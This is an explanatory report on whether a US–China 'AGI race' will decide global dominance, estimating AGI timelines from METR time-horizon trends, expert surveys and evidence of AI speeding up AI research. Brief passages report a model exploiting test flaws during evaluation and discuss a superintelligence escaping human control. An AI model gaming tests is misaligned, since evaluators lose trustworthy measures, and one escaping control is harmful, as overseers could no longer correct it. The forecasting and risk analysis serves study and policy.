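# The AGI race as a national security question: estimating when human-level AI will arrive, and judging whether the United States and China decide who leads

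## The claim and its terms

Politicians, executives and security analysts use the phrase "AGI race" for a competition, chiefly between the United States and China, to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human beings across most intellectual work. Many also predict that the winner will dominate the rest of the century economically and militarily. Governments act on some version of that belief when they decide which chips companies may export and how tightly to regulate AI developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes and opposes the narrative, now well established in the United States, that such a race is already under way.

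### The basic terms

AGI means AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Cognitive work is roughly what a person can do at a desk, such as writing software, drafting a contract, planning a supply route, or designing an experiment. It excludes physical work such as plumbing. Narrow AI handles one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work; Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. Many writers expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly through an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, the improved AI does that research faster, and the cycle repeats.

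AI companies build models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers adjust these numbers by training the program on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date, so a model loses that status as better ones appear. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the parameters. Anyone with the hardware can then run and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. A closed model runs on computers the company controls. Users send requests to those computers, and the company can cut them off.

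Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. Analysts measure it in chips or in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^21 in a hundred days, and ten thousand such chips would perform about 8.6 × 10^25, if they were never idle. Real chips are idle some of the time, so their totals are lower. Training uses compute in one long burst, while running a model uses it for as long as the model is in use. A country with enough chips to train an AGI but too few to run many copies could demonstrate it but would have little capacity to put it to work.

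Estimating when AGI will arrive requires a definition of it, and that definition is not settled. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Johnson, in an account for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence behind that conclusion. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. On this view, current frontier models meet the lower two tiers, and AGI need not reach the top one because few humans ever do.

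The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) gave its expert panel a far more demanding definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming the panel does agree, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with a strong record in forecasting contests.

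People who say AGI arrived by February 2026 and people who expect it around mid-century may agree about what existing models can do. They disagree about whether AGI requires the best performance in several fields or dependable, affordable performance in all of them. A definition can also be too strict in some respects and too loose in others. 80,000 Hours, in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, makes this criticism of the definition on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, because it includes robotics, which lags behind, but requires neither sustained independent work nor new scientific insight. A defence ministry would probably do best to choose a definition tied to a consequence it cares about. AI that could automate weapons research would matter to it long before the same system could do every office job in the country.

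### Who is involved

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, all private companies. Nvidia designs many of the chips they use, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out data centres. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, and Huawei is China's main designer of AI chips.

In the United States, AI policy comes largely from the White House. President Trump ordered his advisers on science, AI and national security to write a national plan (Federal Register, 2025). The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, buys military AI, and the Commerce Department administers export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines abroad. Homeland Security also has a part in the cyber defence of government systems under a June 2026 order, which the White House summarised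 in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In China, the State Council, the government's cabinet, sets national plans, and the ministries for industry and for science carry out much of them. The Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services, and the People's Liberation Army buys military AI. All of these bodies answer to the Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping.

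### The language of supremacy

In September 1957, a month before the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, Andrew Cecil published an article titled "The Soviet challenge for technological supremacy" in an American journal. The term "AI supremacy" applies the same idea to AI. It means a lead in AI large and lasting enough to give one country dominance over others. People dispute whether such a lead is possible.

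The best-known statement of the idea came from Vladimir Putin. On 1 September 2017 he told Russian students that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world", as Meyer (2017) reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, credited the remark with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. In a rarely quoted addition, Putin said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopolist position, according to the Associated Press version that AIwire relayed in *Putin* (2017). He was warning against the outcome as well as predicting it, and he did not specify whether the leader would be a country. He was also speaking for Russia, which the two-country version of the race leaves out.

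A year later Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher turned venture capitalist, published *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order*. Lee argued that deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, had reached a stage where hard work at scale mattered more than invention. He thought this favored China, which had many engineers, aggressive start-ups, state backing and looser rules on personal data. His argument was about who would build the better AI industry from a known method, not who would first build human-level AI. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding, reviewing the book in *Foreign Affairs*, objected that it encouraged zero-sum thinking and overrated the usefulness of Chinese data.

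Trump's order of January 2025 made it official American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". On 14 September 2026, he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" while dismissing fears of AI catastrophe, as Bolt (2026) reported in *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk*. Eight days later, Datoc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* that Trump had declared the country would keep racing to become the undisputed global leader. Trump did not specify what counts as winning AI or what the winner would gain.

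Trump also changed the vocabulary. He had complained about the word "artificial" as early as July 2025, according to the Hindustan Times in *Trump wants to rename term 'Artificial Intelligence'*. On 29 September 2026 he told reporters that "super intelligence" was now the official name and that Xi "loves it", though Trump is the only source for Xi's view in the Hindustan Times report *'Far bigger than internet'*. He then issued an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the definition printed in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the new term covers whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence. That means machine-based systems, arguably including spam filters, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set.

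In *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, Tom's Hardware pointed out that this usage clashes with the technical meaning, and in *'Artificial' or 'super'?*, The Week collected doubts that it will stick. In American government documents, a claim to lead the world in super intelligence may only be a claim to lead in AI, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" to mean systems that do not yet exist.

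### Three things people call a race

Talk of "getting to AGI first" compares AI development to a sporting race, which has a fixed course, a visible finish line and a prize for whoever crosses it first. The runners in such a race do not threaten one another, and the loser goes home unharmed. The comparison fits only if AGI has a recognisable threshold and crossing it delivers the prize. The definitions used by Chen and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute differ so much that two rivals could declare victory decades apart and each be right by its own definition.

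An arms race has no finish line. Each state builds because the other builds, and its arsenal matters only in comparison with the rival's. The cause is often a security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes a rival less safe and provokes a response. The United States had the atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but their competition went on for another four decades. Such a contest can end in a treaty, in exhaustion or in war, and slowing down can be prudent if the rival slows down too. Rendall and colleagues add that AI can't be counted the way planes or missiles can, so each side may misjudge how far ahead or behind it is. They also fear an outcome with no counterpart in sport, in which the competitors cut corners on safety and all lose control of what they have built.

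Countries also compete to adopt a technology. The outcome of that contest depends on diffusion, the spread of an invention into ordinary use across an economy or a military. The inventor does not necessarily come out ahead, and several countries can gain at once. The White House's 2025 *AI Action Plan* describes a "race to achieve global dominance" but, oddly, predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will win, which depends on customers, suppliers and standards. A country could reach AGI a year after a rival and still win on that measure if its firms and army put the technology to work faster.

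People confuse these meanings, and so use evidence for one to support claims about another. The number of Chinese factories that use AI, for example, is good evidence about adoption but poor evidence that China is sprinting towards AGI. Policies do not transfer well between the meanings either. A chip ban that makes sense for holding back a rival near a finish line may, in an arms race, convince the rival to speed up.

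Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, go further and deny that commentators are merely describing an existing race. In their account, claims about a race are used to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, which officials then cite as proof of the race. They compared how American officials, Chinese state media and online publics in both countries discussed R1, the model that DeepSeek released in January 2025 after training it on Nvidia chips with reduced specifications, made for sale in China under American export controls. American officials saw the use of those chips as a leak that called for tighter controls, while Chinese state media saw it as a sign that a blockade had failed. The comparison is good evidence that talk of a race can reinforce itself, but it cannot show that there is no real rivalry, since two governments may exaggerate a rivalry that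 exists.

### Four propositions

The claim that a race between the United States and China will decide who dominates the century combines four propositions:

1. Arrival: AGI will come within the period for which governments plan.
2. Advantage: the first country to have it will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. Rivalry: the United States and China are both racing for it.
4. Exclusivity: no other country or actor can change the result.

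Any of them can be true while the other three are false.

The date AGI arrives does not settle who leads or how much the lead is worth. AGI might come in 2032 and bring its builder little, because rivals copy it within months. China might have spent the preceding years on factory automation instead, and the Netherlands and Taiwan, which supply the most advanced chipmaking machines and chips, might have determined who could run it. The evidence on arrival consists of forecasts and trends in what models can do, and how much a given date matters depends on the planning period chosen. China's government works in five-year plans and the Pentagon budgets five years ahead, but a warship may serve for thirty years or more, so AGI in 2045 is irrelevant to an office planning budgets and pressing for one planning ships. Using the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, the median expert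 gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, assuming it arrives before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it arrives before 2100 gives about 20% by 2039, and the same calculation gives 40% by 2050. These estimates are rough because they combine the medians of two separate questions, but they are far from both "imminent" and "never".

Advantage could hold even if AGI were eighty years off, neither power were pursuing it today and a third country built it first. It concerns the period just after the first success. If an intelligence explosion follows, a head start of months might widen into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. Rendall and colleagues report fears that such AI could find and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a leak-proof missile defence, and so neutralise a nuclear deterrent.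 They also report replies from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that these schemes could be defeated by countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and from other analysts, who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Judging advantage therefore requires knowing how much AI already speeds up AI research, how quickly rivals have matched earlier models, how well developers guard their weights and how long armed forces take to turn an invention into working equipment.

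The rivalry claim requires only that both states believe AGI is worth racing for. They can exhaust themselves pursuing it even if it does not arrive in time, would not give either of them a lasting lead, and depends on other countries' factories. Nearly every large country now spends money on AI of some kind, so the relevant evidence is what governments and companies commit to AGI in particular. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but its recommendation does not show that the government has committed to one. China's national AI plan of 2017 set a goal of world leadership in AI generally, rather than in AGI. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, the rivalry claim is currently false, however good Chinese models are.

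It also matters whether companies or states are racing. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) separates commercial AGI, which companies would build for customers and profit, from state-grade AGI for defence and intelligence. Firms in both countries could be racing to build commercial AGI while neither state has decided to pursue the state-grade kind. Max acknowledges that the separation is incomplete, because state programmes can take over civilian advances by hiring, copying or spying.

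Exclusivity, finally, could be true even if AGI is remote, the prize is small and neither government is trying to build it. It means only that no other actor has the chips, money and engineers to affect the outcome. Testing it requires looking at who controls each step in making advanced chips, who else could train a frontier model, and what smaller countries can do with open-weight models trained by others. "Actor" has to include companies that defy or outpace their own governments. On Rendall and colleagues' argument, it also has to include the AI itself, because a superintelligence that escaped human control might end up dominant, in which case neither country would have won.

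The four propositions are logically separate, but they affect one another in practice. A government that believes in arrival and advantage has a strong motive to race, even if it is wrong, and its racing may bring arrival forward. This makes it hard to put a single probability on the whole claim. A person who is 70% confident of each proposition should be about 24% confident of all four if they are independent (0.7⁴). If the propositions tend to be true or false together, the figure is higher, but it cannot exceed 70%.

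## Estimating the date from trends in AI capability

A forecaster can estimate when AGI will arrive by extrapolating from the progress of past models. The forecaster chooses a measure of capability, fits a trend to its growth, decides what level counts as AGI (or as an AI that can do AI research unaided), extends the trend to that level, and corrects for whatever the measure leaves out. The arithmetic is easy, and most disagreement is about the target level, the corrections, and whether growth will stay steady.

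### How a time horizon is measured

Forecasters most often use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The version of the test used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours.

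METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a task's length by timing people. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If nobody has completed the task, an expert or a METR researcher estimates its length. The AI then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

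METR next fits a curve to each model's results. In the notation of METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), slightly rearranged, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. The curve therefore predicts success on about 74% of attempts at two-hour tasks and 30% at 48-hour tasks.

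A 12-hour horizon describes how difficult the work is, and the model usually finishes much sooner than a person would. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Four doubling times from one chart

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours six months later. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached about 17.4 hours in April 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file. The older figures are not strictly comparable with the newer ones because in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical error that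 had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Estimates of the horizon's doubling time differ mostly because they start from different years. In January 2026, METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The widely quoted figure of "four months" is close to the 131-day estimate. Metavert reports that after the March correction, METR's fit since 2023 gives 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. If the horizon doubles every 196 days, it grows less than fourfold in a year, and if it doubles every 89 days, it grows about seventeenfold.

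Using the 89-day figure assumes that whatever changed in 2024 will last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the change to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing. The 89-day figure also rests on few models and depends on the tasks tested, since METR's previous, smaller set of tasks gave 109 days for the same period.

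Some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models crossed that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so any trend that includes those years overstates the pace of progress. But the easy stretch doesn't explain all of the growth. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, both outside that stretch, the horizon doubled about three and a half times in just under a year, or roughly once every 100 days. Two models are limited evidence, but they do not suggest that growth collapsed after the easy stretch.

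ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human task times due to failed attempts, tasks with few testers and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons were much less certain, because a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between two testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It remains untested whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong.

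### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

METR warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long and none takes more than 30 hours, so they give little evidence of where a strong model begins to fail. The human data is also weakest for the long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26.

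Because there are so few long tasks, the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR tested this on Opus 4.6 by changing the model's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, the fitted horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the figure to 7 hours 11 minutes.

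Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted those runs as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Metavert notes that METR considered none of the three estimates robust. The highest is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or a year and a half of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

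METR published a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Some of them are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*.

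### A worked example

Suppose that AI counts as an automated researcher once it can complete a task that takes a person a work-year of 2,000 hours. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours would require an increase of about 167 times, or 7.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, that would take just under 30 months, until mid-2028.

An 80% success rate is a more demanding standard. The starting point drops to 70 minutes, so the horizon must double 10.7 times.

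| Doubling time | Work-year task at 50% success | Work-year task at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | late 2027 | autumn 2028 |
| about 4 months | mid-2028 | autumn 2029 |
| 131 days | autumn 2028 | end of 2029 |
| 196 days | early 2030 | late 2031 |

Requiring 80% postpones the date by about ten months at the fastest rate and 22 months at the slowest. The shape of the trend stays the same, provided the two horizons keep growing in parallel, as they roughly have so far.

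The estimated date depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting point. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, starting from the low end delays the 50% date by only five months, and starting from the high end brings it forward by nine. Lengthening the doubling time from 89 days to 196 delays the date by more than two years.

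The 2,000-hour threshold is a convention. A one-month threshold, about 167 working hours, would require 3.6 fewer doublings and be reached 14 months sooner at the four-month rate. It is also unclear what a year-long task would be. METR (2026) pointed out in January that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects involve other people. A three-year horizon might therefore mean that an AI can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager or completely alone, and no task in the suite distinguishes the two.

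Such forecasts become outdated quickly. METR defended an extrapolation of the long-run trend that put a one-month horizon in 2030. A few weeks later, extrapolating from Opus 4.6 gave early 2028, even with 196-day doublings, because recent models are well above the old trend line. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes a similar experience in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. When she made her forecasts at the start of 2026, the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Mythos Preview came close to that in April.

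### Correcting for what the tasks leave out

METR's curve cannot measure AI performance well at the high reliability that many jobs need. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Opus 4.6's curve gives a 98% horizon of about one minute, but that number is close to meaningless because the curve's shape at that end depends on occasional failures at trivial tasks. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon properly.

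Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, built much of his case in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* on this gap. He called 50% a low bar, complained that there is no data at 95% or 99%, and pointed out that the chart covers software tasks, not general intelligence. He also attributed much of the recent gain to tools attached to the models, such as code interpreters, and doubted that spending more on the models themselves would continue it. He is right that a 50% horizon does not show that anyone can delegate the work. But if horizons at higher success rates double at the same rate, requiring more reliability only delays the date by a fixed amount. METR expects that they do, though it has measured this only at 50% and 80%. The source of the gains matters less to a security planner, since a model with tools does the same work whether the gains came from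 the model or the tools.

His point about scope is harder to answer. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model uses a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. If both horizons double every four months, closing that gap would take about five to six and a half doublings, or roughly two years. Forecasts would have to allow for that delay if AGI is defined to include ordinary office work, but perhaps not if it is limited to AI research.

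The tasks are also much tidier than real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are so contrived, and the human testers so few and unrepresentative, that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. If ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is right, the objection to the testers weakens individual horizons more than the trend. The objection to the tasks is stronger, because a computer must be able to score most of them, and developers can train models intensively on anything a computer can score. According to Newsroom America, METR's November suite also required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

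Companies' records of their own work offer a check on the benchmark. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimated how often agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) finished real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

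On METR's benchmark, Opus 4.6 would already have passed about 70% of three-hour tasks in February. Naam's objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is based on this kind of discrepancy. He argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that benchmark trends greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

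A rough calculation supports part of Naam's case. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two task lengths gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, or one doubling every five months. At that rate, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in late 2030, more than two years later than the benchmark's four-month doublings imply. On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely grows, from about 13 minutes to 16, though this estimate requires extending each curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported. Naam's case therefore looks strong on reliability but weaker on the 50% trend, where performance on real work lags behind the benchmark but is improving only a little more slowly. It also depends mostly on one company's estimates, and he acknowledges that Anthropic has not released comparable data.

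### AI 2027 and the assumption of shrinking doublings

Unlike the worked example, the best-known forecasts do not assume that every doubling takes equally long. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates first coding and then AI research during 2027, and each step speeds up the next. The group later built a forecasting model in which the rate of doubling can change and the first milestone is an "Automated Coder".

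There is a decent reason to expect AI time horizons to start doubling faster. A person who can run a two-year project can usually run a four-year one, so further doublings should eventually require no new skills, and an AI with all the necessary skills would have no upper limit on its time horizon. METR calls this a good argument that horizons will at some point grow faster than exponentially.

Changes in the doubling time have a large effect on the dates. If the horizon again starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and first doubles in four months, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches 2,000 hours in late 2027 instead of mid-2028. Infinitely many doublings would take only 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in June 2029. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, because the remaining problems are harder, the horizon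 does not reach 2,000 hours until July 2029.

Existing data are barely enough to distinguish these cases. When METR compared different growth curves for models released up to March 2025, a steady exponential fitted much better than a curve that rises to infinity. Growth has since been faster, which could mean that doubling times are shrinking or that the rate stepped up once in 2024. METR found that changing the corresponding setting in the AI Futures model can move the forecast arrival of the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. There is little evidence for choosing that setting, so a forecast from such a model depends heavily on the modellers' judgement.

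Outside assessments of *AI 2027* differ depending on what they compare it with. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors) that AI research at Anthropic was speeding up several months ahead of the scenario. Naam found that AI was far behind the scenario in the length of real research tasks it could complete. Both could be right, since AI assistants may greatly speed up a laboratory's research even if they still cannot finish long tasks alone.

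In November 2026 the AI Futures Project updated its forecast again, moving its dates earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi disagreed slightly with the project's view of 2027, putting the chance that AI fully automates AI research that year somewhat below 50%.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

An intelligence explosion requires each AI improvement to speed up research by more than the work needed for the next improvement grows. Suppose a new model makes research 30% faster but the next equal advance takes 20% more work. The next model then takes 92% as long to develop as the last (1.2/1.3), and the intervals keep shrinking if the pattern holds. If the new model makes research only 10% faster, the next one takes 9% longer, and progress slows even though AI is helping. Forecasts of an explosion assume that the first pattern holds and that shortages of chips, data or time for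 experiments do not interrupt it.

The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from Anthropic. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has committed to stronger security and monitoring once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did in the earlier period, with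 a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

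Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He wrote that AI was speeding up research but that it was hard to say exactly how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR also gave two reasons why the estimate might be too high. The index covers easily checked tasks, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

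Anthropic's staff gave a much larger number in informal polls. Users of the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the estimates are right, the company as a whole may have gained much less. If AI makes part of the research process 12 times faster but the whole process only twice as fast, that part is about 55% of the original work. Infinitely fast AI on the same part would make the whole process only 2.2 times as fast. To go well beyond that, AI would have to take over the rest of the work, which probably includes choosing research directions and judging ambiguous results. METR's November tests found models weak at both.

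A doubled pace is a large speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi. But this doesn't show that the speed-up will keep growing. Anthropic's documentation for two earlier models put the figure at 1.5 or more and then at 1.7, compared with METR's 1.9. These estimates are weak evidence of a trend because they came within weeks of one another, and METR's was higher than the 1.7 because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review and had no confidence in that conclusion.

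A forecast that includes this feedback must also avoid counting it twice. If AI was already speeding up research in early 2026, the doubling times measured from that period's models include some of the effect. Applying METR's factor of two would shorten a four-month doubling time to two months and bring a work-year horizon forward to the spring of 2027, partly by counting the same acceleration again.

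## Estimating the date from surveys and forecasting platforms

A forecaster who fits a trend must still judge whether growth will last and how well the tested tasks represent real work. Organisers of surveys and forecasting platforms collect that judgement from other people. Respondents give human-level AI an even chance of arriving by years that range from about 2030 to 2098. Much of that spread comes from whom the organisers ask, how they word the milestone, and how they combine the answers.

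### Researchers' dates and the wording of the question

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The best-known round, in October 2023, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked about "high-level machine intelligence" rather than AGI, and defined it as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility, regardless of adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The combined answers gave a 10% chance of reaching this point by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

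The 2047 date assumes no major disruption, which presumably rules out a war that cuts off the supply of advanced chips. This assumption matters to a defence ministry because planning for such a war is part of its job.

Grace and colleagues asked each person for three estimates, such as the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. Outlying forecasts affect an average more than a median. If three forecasters put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 2%, 10% and 60%, the median is 10% but the average is 24%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, so the two groups could survey the same people and publish different dates.

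The form of the question had a surprisingly large effect. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The fixed-probability group reached even odds after 17 years, in 2040, and the fixed-year group after 34, in 2057. That 17-year gap is wider than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a shift many commentators took as a sign of how much ChatGPT had changed researchers' minds.

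When AI Impacts asked a different group of respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable, they gave a far later date, with even odds by 2116. This is hard to reconcile with 2047, since an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that did every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. They note that the occupation question lacked the assumption about disruption, and that respondents had first considered truck drivers, surgeons and whichever job they thought would be among the last to be automated. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully. If a change of wording can move the answer by 69 years, many respondents probably had no settled date in mind.

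Writers on the race tend to quote only the earlier figure. Rendall and colleagues, for example, introduce AGI with the 2047 date, which they attribute to 2,778 "leading experts". Only 1,714 answered that question, and participants qualified by publishing at one of the six venues.

AI Impacts asked researchers the same questions again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the even-odds date had moved to 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. The respondents answered before the release of DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and so before most of the recent growth in time horizons.

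AI Impacts sent that survey to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. With a response rate of 10%, the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This makes bias on the traits they could observe less likely, but people with strong views about AGI may still have been keener to take part. AI Impacts says in the *FAQ* on its methods that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's robustness.

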